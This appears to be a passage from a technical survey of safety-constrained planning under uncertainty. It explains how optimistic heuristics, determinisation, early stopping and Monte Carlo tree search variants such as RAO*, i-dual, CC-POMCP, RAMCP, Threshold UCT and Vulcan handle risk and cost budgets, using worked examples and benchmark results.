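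### Planning for lucky outcomes

Many low estimates come from determinisation, which turns a problem with uncertain outcomes into one with certain outcomes. In the all-outcomes version, each outcome of an action becomes a separate action that the planner can choose. On the icy map, "climb and reach the ridge" and "climb and slide back" become two actions, and the planner picks the first. It estimates that the ridge route takes 8 minutes and does 2 units of damage, but the true averages are 10 minutes and 3 units.

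This estimate is a valid lower bound on the average cost. *Landmark-Assisted Monte Carlo Planning* (Chan, Roberts and Nau, 2025) proves that for every run that reaches the goal, the determinised problem has a plan that passes through the same states. The cheapest determinised plan therefore costs no more than the cheapest run, and so no more than the average. Trevizan and colleagues calculate the constraint heuristics for i-dual in the determinised problem.

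For a chance constraint, however, the bound is very weak. If any run avoids the forbidden states, the determinised risk is 0, even if the probability of such a run is only 1 percent. The estimate is then too low by the full true risk, which is always at least as large as the overrun. The search can prune a branch only when every possible run ends in a violation.

The other common version, single-outcome determinisation, keeps one outcome of each action, such as the most likely one. Its cost estimates can be too low or too high. If the vehicle slid back 60 percent of the time, the most likely outcome of every climb would be a slide, and the determinised map would have no route by the ridge.

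Determinisation became popular through FF-Replan, a planner that relied on it entirely. FF-Replan determinises the problem, calls FF, a fast planner for problems without uncertainty, and follows the resulting plan until something unexpected happens, then makes a new plan from its current state (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007, *FF-Replan*). The single-outcome version won the first international probabilistic planning competition in 2004. The all-outcomes version did not officially enter the 2006 competition, but it outperformed all the entrants in tests on the same problems.

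Most of those problems had no serious dead ends, so an unlucky outcome only caused delay. Results were mixed on the problems with dead ends. One 2004 problem offers two routes, only one of which has spare tyres. Each version of FF-Replan reached the goal in 7 of 30 attempts, while another entrant succeeded in all 30. In a problem where blocks can explode, the two versions succeeded in 3 and 5 of 30 attempts, but no other planner succeeded, including those that reasoned about probabilities. In 2006, the all-outcomes version succeeded in 82 percent of attempts at a set of tyre problems. Yoon and colleagues found that many of these did not require choosing a route carefully, and that in others the planner had apparently been lucky.

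Triangle tireworld, a problem that Little and Thiébaux (2007) introduced in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, exposes the weakness more reliably. A car has to cross a triangular network of roads, and in the version that Chan and colleagues use, each move causes a flat tyre half the time. According to *ASNets* (2019), every location along the outer edges has a spare tyre, but only some interior locations do. The policy most likely to succeed takes the longest route, around the outside. Determinised heuristics ignore flat tyres and draw the search towards short, risky routes through the middle. On a five-move route without spares, the car arrives only if the first four moves cause no flat, and the probability of that is 1/16. In the determinised problem, this route always succeeds and looks better than any longer one.

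Chan and colleagues tested the effect with landmarks, which are conditions that every successful plan must satisfy at some point. Their planner extracts landmarks from the determinised problem and uses them as subgoals. It uses simulated runs to estimate each action's value for reaching the next landmark and the final goal, then chooses actions by a weighted average of the two. In triangle tireworld, the quickest way to the first landmark leads onto an unsafe road. With 200 or more simulated runs per decision, the planner reached the goal every time when it gave no weight to landmarks, but only 8 to 47 percent of the time when it gave them some.

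More computing time did not solve the problem. With 5,000 simulated runs per decision, the versions that used landmarks still succeeded only 17 to 47 percent of the time. The landmarks were correct, since every successful plan passes through them. But their weight stayed in the final choice of action, so a better estimate of the value for the final goal could not override it. Landmarks often helped elsewhere, significantly improving performance on 25 of 29 problems without dead ends and 11 of 29 problems with dead ends.

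Arief and colleagues found a similar failure in their warehouse, where the robot slips sideways on 10 percent of moves. A planner that determinised the map and replanned produced a policy that led to contact in 27.3 percent of runs, compared with 1.6 percent for the best policy. The planner included the average cost of each step but not the cost of where a slip might take the robot, and much of the contact comes from slips into an area where people work.

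They corrected this by changing the cost of each step on the determinised map to

cost of the step + expected remaining cost after the move − remaining cost from the intended state.

The last two terms together are the average penalty for landing somewhere else. If the corrected cost is never negative, an ordinary shortest-path search on the determinised map finds an optimal policy. The remaining costs are unknown at first, so the planner repeats the search three times per run, updating them each time. The corrected planner reached the best possible contact rate of 1.6 percent. It needed about 15,000 operations per run, compared with 772 for the uncorrected version and 165,000 for a standard method that had the true probabilities.

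Yoon and colleagues suggest hindsight optimisation as another remedy. The program draws all the random outcomes in advance, finds the best plan for that draw, and repeats this many times. The planner can use the drawn outcomes but cannot choose them. On the icy map, the true minimum average damage is 3 units. The determinised estimate is 2, and hindsight optimisation gives about 2.94. This is still slightly low because the planner takes the quarry road in the rare draws where the vehicle would slide back more than four times.

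### Leaving out knock-on harm

An estimate can also be too low because it omits some consequences. *CaSCo* (Kumar, Liu and Sung, 2026) studies a robot arm that reaches for an object on a cluttered shelf or table and may push other things aside. Each object has a risk weight, low for a cardboard box and high for a glass bottle. If the arm pushes a box into a bottle, both weights count. A physics simulator predicts what each movement will displace. There is no budget, so the planner looks for the route with the lowest total risk.

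CaSCo guides its search with a heuristic that counts the objects the arm displaces directly and leaves out those that other objects knock over. This count is a lower bound because the directly displaced objects are a subset of all displaced objects. Kumar and colleagues also tested a planner whose objective had the same omission. It simulated how the scene would change but penalized only direct contact.

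Suppose one route touches a box of weight 1 and pushes it into a bottle of weight 10, while another touches only a can of weight 4. If only the heuristic leaves out the bottle, the search initially estimates the first route's cost at 1, then simulates the collision, raises the cost to 11 and chooses the route that touches the can. If the objective leaves out the bottle, the first route still costs 1 after the simulation, so the planner returns it and the bottle falls.

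The experiments covered 20 shelf scenes and 20 table scenes. These are the median results:

| Where the planner ignored knock-on harm | Risk, shelf | Risk, table | Objects knocked over indirectly, shelf | Objects knocked over indirectly, table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 18.5 | 25 | 3 | 3 |
| In the heuristic | 18.5 | 25 | 3 | 3 |
| In the objective | 26 | 38 | 6 | 7 |

The heuristic had no effect on risk and cut median planning time from 31 to 11 seconds on the shelf and from 122 to 26 seconds on the table. In a scene-by-scene comparison of the planners by Kumar and colleagues, leaving knock-on harm out of the objective increased risk by an average of about 7 units on the shelf and 12 on the table.

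They measured these risks by replaying each route in a fresh simulation. The replay shows what the planner's objective missed, but it uses the same kind of physics model as the planner. If the simulator wrongly predicts that a bottle will stay upright, the full objective omits that harm too. On a real robot, CaSCo therefore compares the scene with its prediction after each movement and replans if the difference is too large.

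Leaving the harm of a failure out of the cost model can be particularly misleading when the failure ends the task. In an early version of their study, Arief and colleagues found that a learning algorithm with optimistic estimates sought the crash state, because it estimated low costs for untried actions and a crashed robot incurred no further costs. A remaining cost of 0 after a crash was correct in that model, so a more accurate heuristic would not have helped. Arief and colleagues fixed the objective by adding a penalty for crashing.

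### Choosing the branch that looks best

An estimator that is right on average can still be too low for most of the branches the search keeps. Suppose ten branches each do 12 units of damage and the budget is 10. Each estimate is equally likely to be 3 units too high or 3 too low, independently of the others. The search prunes the branches estimated at 15 and keeps those estimated at 9. On average it keeps five, all of them underestimated. The chance that it prunes all ten is only 1 in 1,024.

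Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. The option that looks best among many tends to be one whose estimate is too favourable, and having more options makes this worse. If all branches have the same true cost and their estimation errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 unit, the lowest estimate is on average about 1.5 units too low among 10 branches and about 3.2 units too low among 1,000.

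Lower bounds have the same problem, even though they are never too high. If two routes each take 20 minutes but are estimated at 19 and 14, the search starts with the one estimated at 14. In a constrained search, the order favours branches whose time is underestimated, and pruning leaves those whose damage is underestimated.

Expanding a branch gradually removes the effect, since it replaces estimates with the costs in the model. As the search follows the second route, that route looks slower and slower until the first looks better. The curse does lasting harm if the final choice still depends on estimates, for example from a trained model. A second estimate of the chosen plan helps if its errors are independent of those in the first. In the example with ten branches, new estimates for the survivors would again average 12 units, and about half would reveal the overrun. Running the same estimator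 again does not help if it repeats its errors.

### When optimism is harmless

*Subgoaling Relaxation-based Heuristics for Numeric Planning with Infinite Actions* (Aso-Mollar, Aineto and colleagues, 2025) illustrates why an optimistic estimate can justify rejecting a plan but not accepting it. Its planner handles actions with adjustable settings, such as how far to turn or how much to pour. To estimate the distance to the goal, the planner replaces each action with a few fixed ones that combine the extreme values of its effects.

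In one of their examples, an action has two settings, u from 0 to 4 and v from 3 to 5. It adds 2u + v to a quantity x and u − 3v to a quantity y. The largest possible gain in x is 13, and the smallest possible loss in y is 5. The simplified problem therefore includes an action that raises x by 13 and lowers y by only 5. No actual choice of u and v does this, because a gain of 13 requires u = 4 and v = 5, which reduces y by 11.

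Aso-Mollar and colleagues prove that if the original problem has a solution, the simplified one does too. The planner can therefore safely discard any state from which even the simplified problem has no solution. But the simplified problem can have a solution when the original has none, because a simplified plan may rely on the impossible action. The planner uses the simplified problem only for estimates and searches for the plan itself among the real actions.

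The same separation keeps optimism harmless under a safety limit, which is why i-dual never returns an infeasible policy, whatever its heuristics. For optimism to cost nothing but computing time, several conditions have to hold:

1. The estimate is a true lower bound in the model, so that pruning never removes a feasible plan.
2. Before returning a plan, the search checks it against the limit using the model's actual costs and probabilities. FF-Replan skips this step, because it checks only that a plan works when every outcome is the one it chose.
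3. The model includes all the harm that the limit is supposed to prevent. A planner that charges only for direct contact can pass its own check and still break the bottle.
4. The agent does not act on a branch until the plan has passed the check.
5. The search has enough time to finish. In the fast corridor with twenty branching levels, it has to expand more than a million useless states before it starts on the slow corridor, and until then it has no feasible plan to return.

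## Stopping the search early

A planner often has to return a plan before its search has finished, for example when a road is about to close or a dispatcher is waiting. An anytime algorithm can return its current plan whenever someone stops it.

With ordinary A*, stopping early only affects the quality of the answer. On the map without ice, A* finds the 8-minute ridge route before the 7-minute quarry route, so stopping between the two gives a route that is one minute longer. A damage budget doesn't change this as long as the outcome of every action is certain. Once a route reaches the clinic, its damage total no longer includes an estimate, so the planner can check the exact total in the model before returning the route.

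When outcomes are uncertain, the current plan is a policy with many branches, and the search may have followed only some of them to the end. It tests the policy against the limit using lower bounds for the unexamined branches, which it replaces with the model's actual costs by the time it finishes. Until then, the policy's total is only a lower bound, so it can be within the limit even when its actual cost under the model is not.

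### Interrupting RAO*

Chatterjee, Elgyütt and colleagues give a counterexample in *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives*. It has seven states, and the agent always knows which one it is in:

| State | What happens there |
|---|---|
| s (start) | Any action leads to t or u, with probability 1/2 each |
| t | Action a leads to v; action b leads to w or x, with probability 1/2 each |
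| u | Any action leads to y |
| v | Reward of 10 |
| w | Reward of 10,000 |
| x and y | Forbidden, with negative rewards |

The agent should earn as much as possible on average, but its probability of reaching x or y must not exceed 2/3.

Suppose RAO* explores s, t, v, w and x, and someone stops it before it explores u. With the myopic heuristic, the estimated risk at u is 0. Action b looks best at t because it has an even chance of earning 10,000, and the estimated risk of the whole policy is

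1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/4.

This is well within the limit of 2/3. But u always leads to y, so the true risk is

1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1 = 3/4.

Every deterministic policy that chooses b at t has this risk, whatever it does at u. But a feasible policy exists, because choosing a at t gives a total risk of 1/2.

As at the old bridge, a low estimate for one outcome has loosened the limit for the other. The allowance at t is 4/3 instead of 1/3, so b passes although its risk is 1/2. Expanding u would have corrected the mistake immediately, but the heuristic determines the order of expansion, and RAO* may not reach u before the search stops. If RAO* runs to the end, it finds the best deterministic policy.

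### Interrupting i-dual

Trevizan and colleagues guarantee that the policy i-dual returns when it finishes is feasible. They make no such claim about an interrupted run, so what follows is an inference from how the algorithm works.

On the icy map, i-dual's first policy always sends the vehicle to the quarry and appears to do 3 units of damage, although the true figure is 6. Someone who stopped the search here would get a policy that exceeds the budget of 5. The policy would also have no action for the quarry, because i-dual has not expanded it yet.

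The next policy takes the quarry route in two thirds of runs and the ridge route in the rest, with the ridge still unexpanded. This policy is feasible because the estimate of 1 unit at the ridge is exact. But i-dual has only a lower bound there, and the constraint row would be the same if the true value were 10. Meeting the constraint row therefore doesn't prove that a policy is feasible if the policy can still reach an artificial goal.

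### Adding an upper bound

The remedy, which ARCS also uses, is to store a second estimate for each unexamined state, an upper bound on the lowest constraint cost achievable from there. If a plan's lower bound exceeds the limit, the planner discards it. If its upper bound is within the limit, the planner can return it. If the limit falls between the two, the planner has to examine the plan further.

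No probability exceeds 1, so 1 is always a valid upper bound on risk. In the counterexample, setting the upper bound at u to 1 gives the policy that chooses b a risk between 1/4 and 3/4. The limit of 2/3 falls within this range, so the planner can't return this policy. The policy that chooses a has a risk between 0 and 1/2, so the planner can return it without examining u.

The gap between the bounds closes as the search finds outcomes that end well. Suppose the vehicle keeps trying to climb the icy ridge until it succeeds, and more than 5 units of damage counts as a violation. Before the search, the risk could be anything from 0 to 1. Half of all runs succeed at the first attempt and reach the clinic with 2 units of damage, so examining that attempt lowers the upper bound to 1/2:

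| Attempts examined | Lower bound on risk | Upper bound on risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |

After four slides, the vehicle is certain to exceed 5 units, so the lower bound rises to equal the upper bound. With a limit of 15 percent, the planner can return the policy after examining three attempts. With a limit of 10 percent, it must also examine the fourth. With a limit of 5 percent, the fourth attempt proves that the policy is unsafe.

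A search that has to produce a safe plan quickly should therefore not always expand the state that looks best. It may do better to expand the one that contributes most to the gap, which is the probability of reaching the state multiplied by the difference between its bounds. In the counterexample this is u, which accounts for the whole gap of 1/2. (RAMCP, the sampling planner that Chatterjee and colleagues propose, lowers its upper bound as it finds simulated runs that end well.)

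Expected damage has no natural maximum, so its upper bound at a state is infinite until the planner has at least one complete plan for finishing from there. With finite upper bounds, i-dual could solve its linear program a second time, using them in the constraint row. Suppose the remaining damage is at most 2 units from the ridge and at most 4 from the quarry. The ridge route then does at most 4 units of damage on average and the quarry route at most 6, so the planner can safely take each in half of all runs. This policy takes 8.5 minutes on average, compared with 8 for the best one. Once i-dual expands the ridge and finds only 1 unit of remaining damage there, it can return the best policy.

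With several budgets, the upper bounds at a state must all come from the same way of completing the plan. At the junction where one road causes less damage and the other uses less fuel, the planner can keep either damage or fuel to 1 unit, but not both. If it used both figures as upper bounds, it would accept a plan that neither road can complete within budget.

### An anytime algorithm for aircraft routing

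A planner can also avoid the problem by checking only complete policies, which contain no unexamined states. *An Anytime Algorithm for Chance Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2021) applies an algorithm of this kind to aircraft routing, where the planner has to keep the probability of a violation below a set limit and has little time to replan when conditions change.

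Hong and Williams (2022), in *Hierarchical Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Planning via Cost Budget Allocation*, explain the algorithm for problems with expected budgets. Its first stage replaces the budget with a price, λ, for each unit by which a policy exceeds it. For a single constraint cost, the penalised cost of policy π is

L(λ, π) = C₀(π) + λ (C₁(π) − u₁).

For any fixed λ, finding the policy with the lowest L is an ordinary problem without a budget. The result is a complete policy, and the planner can calculate its expected constraint cost. If the policy is within budget and has a lower primary cost than the current plan, it replaces that plan.

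The lowest L is also a lower bound on the primary cost of the best feasible policy. A feasible policy stays within the budget, so its λ term is zero or negative and its L is at most its primary cost.

On the icy map with a budget of 5, there are two deterministic policies. The ridge takes 10 minutes and does 3 units of damage, so its L is 10 − 2λ. The quarry takes 7 minutes and does 6 units, so its L is 7 + λ. The calculation for three values of λ is:

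| λ | L for the ridge | L for the quarry | Policy with the lowest L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 7 | Quarry, which is over budget |
| 2 | 6 | 9 | Ridge, which is feasible |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | Tie |

After trying λ = 2, the planner has a feasible plan, the 10-minute ridge route. The tie at λ = 1 gives the highest lower bound, 8 minutes. If the planner stops now, it returns the ridge route and can report that no feasible policy is more than 2 minutes faster. CARL, an algorithm by Schmalz and Trevizan, uses λ in a similar way but combines the tied policies into a randomised one, which here achieves the 8-minute bound.

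The second stage keeps the best λ and goes through the deterministic policies in order of increasing L. It replaces the current plan whenever it finds a better feasible policy, and stops when L reaches the current plan's primary cost. On the icy map no other policies remain, so the ridge is the best deterministic choice.

Any plan the algorithm returns is therefore feasible in the model, and the planner can bound how far the plan's primary cost is from the best. But the algorithm has nothing to return until it finds its first feasible policy. The upper and lower bounds here are on the primary cost, not on risk as in the previous section.

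Hong and Williams used the algorithm in a planner for a simulated robot that must leave a burning building with six rooms. Each door is locked with probability 0.1, and each hazardous location does 50 units of damage. They tried seven budgets, from 0.01 to 10 units of expected damage, and compared their planner with a mixed-integer program that took 127 to 405 seconds to find the best policy. After 10 percent of that time, their planner had a feasible policy for only two of the seven budgets. After 20 percent, it had one for all seven, each within 1.74 percent of the optimum. The planner used a lower bound of 0 on damage throughout, which could slow the search but could not make an unsafe policy pass the check.

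Hong (2023), in *Risk-bounded Programming using Constrained, Hierarchical, Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, applied a later system, Zeppelin, to commercial flights from departure to arrival. Zeppelin found its first safe plan in one twentieth of the time the best existing method needed. It came within 1.6 percent of the optimum with little further computation.

The two-stage approach works less well when several budgets conflict. In *Finding Optimal Deterministic Policies for Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, Schmalz and Trevizan (2024) tested Hong and Williams's 2023 version. On four search-and-rescue problems with a single fuel budget, it found a feasible policy in all 120 runs, with an average optimality gap of at most 1.5 percent. On nine versions of triangle tireworld, it found no feasible policy in any of 270 runs, with time limits ranging from 30 seconds to 30 minutes.

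In these tireworld problems, the car can pick up a spare tyre in several ways, each with its own budget. Many policies have the same penalised cost, but most exceed one of the budgets, so the second stage has to go through a very large number of policies before it finds one that meets them all.

Schmalz and Trevizan also tested i²-dual-det, a descendant of i-dual that finds deterministic policies. The standard version is not an anytime algorithm, but some variants accept approximate solutions to the partial problems and can return a feasible policy as soon as they find one that reaches no unexpanded states. One variant found a feasible policy in 13 to 28 of the 30 runs on each tireworld problem, but in none of the runs on the two larger search-and-rescue problems.

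### While no plan is certified

A planner that has not yet certified a plan can continue searching, use a fallback, or decline to act. Continuing makes sense if waiting is safe. A parked vehicle can usually wait, but an aircraft burns fuel while its planner searches, so the planner has to subtract that fuel from its fuel budget.

A fallback is a simple plan that the planner has already checked from the current state. On the icy map, "always take the ridge" causes 3 units of damage on average, and the planner can calculate this without searching for anything better. If it does this calculation first, it has a feasible plan from the beginning. Keeping a fallback available while the agent is moving is harder, because the agent's state keeps changing.

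If the planner returns no plan, it should report whether it has proved that no feasible plan exists or has merely not found one. In the first case someone has to change the limit or the task, while in the second more time may be enough. Lower bounds can quickly prove that no feasible plan exists. On a small block-stacking problem where no policy could stay within the limit, i²-dual-det proved this within a second because one of its partial problems had no solution. The two-stage algorithm has to go through every policy that reaches the goal before it can report the same result, and Schmalz and Trevizan stopped it after 30 minutes and 3,000 policies.

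A planner that requires proof of safety also withholds some safe plans. Under the 10 percent limit, it withholds the climbing policy until it has examined the fourth attempt. This can lose a lot of reward. If u in the counterexample were harmless, choosing b would have a total risk of only 1/4, but a planner interrupted before examining u would still choose a, and on reaching t would earn 10 instead of an average of nearly 5,000.

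This disadvantage is separate from that of a strict limit. In the burning building, tightening the damage budget from 10 units to 0.01, which allows at most one run in 5,000 to enter a hazardous location, made the best policy only about 2.5 percent slower. But the planner took time to find that policy, and a robot that waits in a burning building may also be in danger.

The model should therefore include the risk of waiting. Suppose the limit is 5 percent, staying put has a risk of 30 percent, and the best available plan has a risk between 3 and 20 percent. The planner can't certify that the plan meets the limit, but even the plan's upper bound is lower than the risk of staying put, so the planner should take the plan and report that its risk may exceed the limit.

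## Monte Carlo tree search under a safety limit

i-dual and RAO* need the exact probability of every outcome of each action they expand. This is impractical for a drive through city traffic, which can have far too many states to list. A simulator can still play out one drive at a time, and Monte Carlo tree search plans from such simulated runs. It is an anytime algorithm that usually decides only the agent's next action. After the agent has taken that action and observed the result, the search runs again from the new state.

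### Four steps and a bonus

The search builds a tree with the current state at its root. For each state in the tree, it stores the number of simulated runs that have passed through, the number that tried each action there, and the average result. Cordeiro, Tardieu and Pautet (2024), in *Shackling Uncertainty using Mixed Criticality in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, describe one round of the search as four steps:

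1. Selection: start at the root and follow promising actions down the tree to a state that still has an untried action.
2. Expansion: add one untried action and the state it leads to.
3. Simulation: continue the run from there with a simple rule, such as choosing actions at random, up to a fixed depth.
4. Backpropagation: add the result to the averages of every state on the way back to the root.

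The search repeats this hundreds or thousands of times, and the agent then takes the action with the best average.

Most papers on tree search maximise a reward instead of minimising a primary cost, which only reverses the signs. The usual selection rule is UCT, short for upper confidence bounds applied to trees. In state s, it picks the action a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + k √( log N(s) / N(s, a) ),

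where Q(s, a) is the average reward after taking a in s, N(s) is the number of visits to s, N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried a there, and k is a constant. The second term is a bonus for actions that the search has rarely tried. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, k is 0.5, and the search has tried the quarry road 90 times with an average reward of 0.70 and the ridge road 10 times with an average of 0.55. The quarry scores 0.70 + 0.11 = 0.81 and the ridge 0.55 + 0.34 = 0.89, so the next simulated run takes the ridge.

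The bonus for a neglected action keeps growing, so the search eventually tries it again. According to *Vulcan*, the probability of choosing a suboptimal policy falls to zero as the number of runs increases, for suitable values of k.

This optimism differs from that of an admissible heuristic. The proof that pruning never loses a feasible plan requires an estimate that is certain not to exceed the true remaining cost, but an average over simulated runs can be too high or too low. If the only simulated run over the icy ridge slides back five times, it does 7 units of damage. A planner that treated this figure as a lower bound would discard a route that does only 3 units on average. The average can also be too low because the simulated runs miss a rare danger. If one run in a hundred enters a flooded tunnel, there is a 60 percent chance that none of 50 simulated runs will enter it.

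The averages also include bad actions that the search tried only to gather information. The estimated damage from a state is therefore often higher than the lowest damage the agent could achieve from there. The gap closes as the search concentrates on the better actions, but until then the overestimate can make a pruning rule discard feasible plans.

### A price on constraint cost

CC-POMCP, a 2018 algorithm, does not prune and, like Hong and Williams's planner, penalizes constraint cost with a weight λ. It raises λ while the policy appears to exceed the budget and lowers λ while the policy appears to be under budget.

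CC-POMCP adjusts λ while its estimates are still changing, unlike Hong and Williams's planner. Zhitnikov and Indelman (2024), in *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning*, note that CC-POMCP and its version for continuous spaces, CPFT-DPW, run only one simulated round between adjustments to save time. The policy is certain to meet the limit only once the search has converged, which in theory takes infinite time. If the search is stopped earlier, λ may still be too low, so that the agent exceeds the limit, or too high, so that it gives up reward unnecessarily.

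Even the right penalty for failure does not always identify the best plan. *Vulcan* gives an example with three actions. The riskiest exceeds the safety limit, and the middle one is the best that meets it. The riskiest action scores highest when the penalty is below 125 and the safest when it is above 125, so no penalty makes the middle action score highest.

CC-POMCP also makes a mistake when it passes the budget on from one decision to the next. Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný and colleagues (2024), in *Threshold UCT*, demonstrate this with a budget of 0.5 and an action that leads to a good or a bad state with equal probability. The bad state always costs 1, which uses up the whole budget on average, so the agent must incur no cost in the good state. But CC-POMCP subtracts only the immediate cost of the action, which is zero here, and still has a budget of 0.5 in the good state. It spends all of it,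 for an expected total of

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75.

More simulated runs would not correct this, because the error is in the update rule.

### Applying the limit when choosing an action

*Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* presents RAMCP for problems where the probability that a run's total reward falls short of a target must not exceed α. The search itself uses ordinary UCT to look for high rewards and does not take α into account.

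Whenever a simulated run reaches the target, RAMCP copies it into a second tree and calculates the exact probabilities along it. Each node there has an upper bound U on the lowest achievable risk. The bound is 1 for anything unexplored and 0 at the end of a successful run. For an action with outcomes of probability pᵢ, it is

U = 1 − Σ pᵢ (1 − Uᵢ).

When search time runs out, RAMCP solves a linear program over the second tree to find the randomised policy with the highest expected reward among those with risk at most α. The program counts every unexplored outcome as a failure.

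If U at the root still exceeds α, RAMCP has not proved that the agent can meet the limit. It then chooses the action with the lowest upper bound on risk, and can report that it has done so. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that if the bound at the root is u after the first search, the probability of falling short over the whole run is at most the larger of u and α. This holds however early the search stops, though u may be close to 1 after a short search.

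In one test, RAMCP planned for a robot in a maze with 67,584 states, where each task brings a reward if it goes well and a penalty if it goes badly. It had 5 seconds to plan the first action and 0.1 seconds for each later one. Tighter safety limits generally reduced the average reward, with some exceptions where the search was too short. The randomised policy earned much more on average than the deterministic one, with 1,167 against 645 at α = 0.41, and 696 against 107 in a smaller maze at α = 0.3.

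The exact calculations in the second tree take a lot of computing time, which Chatterjee and colleagues regard as the main obstacle on larger problems. The search may also spend most of its runs on high-reward but dangerous actions, leaving the linear program few safe ones to choose from.

### Trade-off curves

Threshold UCT, the algorithm of Kurečka and colleagues, considers reward and cost together throughout the search. Each node stores a curve that gives the highest expected reward for every level of expected constraint cost. On the icy map, the curve at the depot has a corner for the ridge, with 3 units of damage and 10 minutes, and a corner for the quarry, with 6 units and 7 minutes. Mixtures of the two routes lie on the line between them. With a budget of 5, the algorithm takes the corners on either side of the budget and chooses the more damaging one with probability

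(5 − 3) / (6 − 3) = 2/3,

which gives the same 8-minute average that i-dual found.

The algorithm also uses the curves to divide the remaining budget among the possible outcomes of an action. In the example where CC-POMCP reaches an expected cost of 0.75, Threshold UCT with accurate curves would allow no cost in the good state and a cost of 1 in the bad state, for an average of 0.5. If no policy appears to fit the budget, Threshold UCT takes the action with the lowest expected cost.

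Threshold UCT is optimistic about cost during its search. It adds an exploration bonus to an action's reward and subtracts it from the action's cost, so rarely tried actions look both more rewarding and less dangerous. It sets the bonus to zero before choosing the agent's real action, so the bonus affects only where the simulated runs go.

The other source of optimism can affect the agent directly. A new node's curve starts with two points: the result of one simulated run, and zero reward at zero cost. The second point prevents one unlucky run from making a branch look hopeless. Zero is a valid lower bound on the cost, but the agent may be unable to achieve it. If the search stops too soon, the algorithm can use budget in other branches that it will need in this one. An interrupted RAO* can make the same mistake. Kurečka and colleagues prove that with enough simulated runs per action, the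 expected cost exceeds the budget by no more than a margin chosen in advance, however small. They do not prove a bound for a search that stops after a fixed number of runs.

They compared the three algorithms on several tasks. In "Avoid", a robot collects gold in a grid with traps that may destroy it. "SoftAvoid" uses the same maps, but each trap adds a small fixed cost and the robot carries on. In the third task, a vehicle in a model of Manhattan accepts or refuses maintenance requests, earns 1 for each job and incurs a cost of 0.1 if it arrives late. Each combination of map, limit and other settings had 300 runs. The table gives the percentage of combinations in which the average cost stayed within the limit, at the longest time allowance:

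| Task | CC-POMCP | RAMCP | Threshold UCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid, small maps | 59 | 69 | 78 |
| Avoid, large maps | 77 | 40 | 76 |
| SoftAvoid, small maps | 92 | 70 | 96 |
| SoftAvoid, large maps | 91 | 52 | 81 |
| Manhattan | 94 | 25 | 75 |

CC-POMCP does well on the larger problems partly because it is so cautious. In Manhattan it refused almost all requests, and Threshold UCT earned up to ten times as much. Kurečka and colleagues attribute this caution to CC-POMCP adjusting its penalty on cost too slowly. Threshold UCT aims for an expected cost right at the limit, so small errors can push the average slightly over. Kurečka and colleagues therefore also counted the combinations in which the expected cost was, with statistical confidence, no more than 0.05 above the limit. By this measure, Threshold UCT succeeded in all the Manhattan tests and RAMCP in 45 percent. The tolerance is fairly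 generous, since the Manhattan limits ranged from 0 to 0.6.

RAMCP did poorly even though it used more computing time than the others. In Manhattan it easily underestimated costs, and its budget for later decisions then grew so large that it effectively ignored the limit. But these tests limited expected cost, so they do not contradict Chatterjee and colleagues' guarantee, which concerns the probability of missing a reward target.

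### Checking each history separately

Chance constraints are hard to combine with tree search because they depend on the risks of all outcomes together, while the search examines one run at a time. *Vulcan* replaces the constraint with a stricter one that the search can check on each history (a sequence of states and actions), even when the rest of the policy is unknown.

Let S be the product of the probabilities that each step in a history is safe. The history's sequence execution risk is

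(1 − S) / S.

Histories that end in failure count as 0. *Vulcan* proves that the average of this quantity over all histories equals the policy's execution risk. If no history's value exceeds the limit, the average cannot either, so the policy is safe.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose a plan has two steps, each with a 5 percent risk. S is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, so the execution risk is 9.75 percent and the sequence execution risk is 10.8 percent. Under a limit of 10 percent, Vulcan would reject this plan even though its execution risk is within the limit.

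The discrepancy is much larger on the icy ridge. If a fourth slide counts as the failure, the fourth attempt has a risk of 1/2, and the history in which it succeeds has a sequence execution risk of 0.5 / 0.5 = 1. Vulcan would delete this attempt under any limit below 100 percent. But the policy's execution risk is 1/16, so RAO* correctly keeps the policy when the limit is 10 percent. Vulcan's condition therefore discards some safe plans, which is the opposite of the error that a lower bound on risk causes.

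Vulcan otherwise searches with UCT. When a simulated run reaches the planning horizon and breaks the condition, Vulcan deletes the last action, and if this leaves a state with no actions, it also deletes the action that led to that state. After the search stops, a clean-up step checks every immediate outcome of the chosen policy that the search has not sampled. If one of them breaks the condition, Vulcan deletes the action responsible and uses the next best one instead.

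The limit then holds over the states that Vulcan has examined, as if every run ended there. There may still be dangers beyond those states. If the search has followed every outcome to the horizon, the policy is complete and the limit holds for all of it.

One test was a game with three slot machines, each with a small chance of breaking and ending the game. In a game of ten plays with a risk limit of 1.25 percent, RAO* took almost an hour to find the best deterministic policy. Given 310 seconds, Vulcan returned a complete policy every time, with an expected reward averaging 1.2 percent below the optimum. On games of up to seven plays, RAO* was about twice as fast as Vulcan. When Vulcan stopped early, it tended to overestimate the reward, because it had not yet found the unlikely outcomes that would have ruled out its policy.

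Vulcan also accepts a limit that rises with the expected reward. It had three minutes to plan a simulated exploration mission with about 35 trillion possible histories. The resulting policy took the vehicle through a narrow gap between obstacles only when earlier measurements indicated enough reward to justify the risk.

### Deleting actions that lead to unsafe beliefs

As in their earlier work, Zhitnikov and Indelman apply the safety threshold to each belief separately, so every belief must give the agent a probability of at least δ of being safe. When the search adds even one belief that fails this test, it deletes the action that led to that belief, along with everything below the action.

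Deleting the action is not enough, because its simulated runs have already changed the averages higher up the tree. Suppose a state has ten visits and an average reward of 6, and four of those visits tried an action that averaged 12 and has now turned out to be unsafe. The remaining six visits have an average of

(10 × 6 − 4 × 12) / 6 = 2.

Zhitnikov and Indelman's algorithm makes this correction at every ancestor. Otherwise the dangerous action would still draw the search to the state above it, even though the agent is no longer allowed to take that action.

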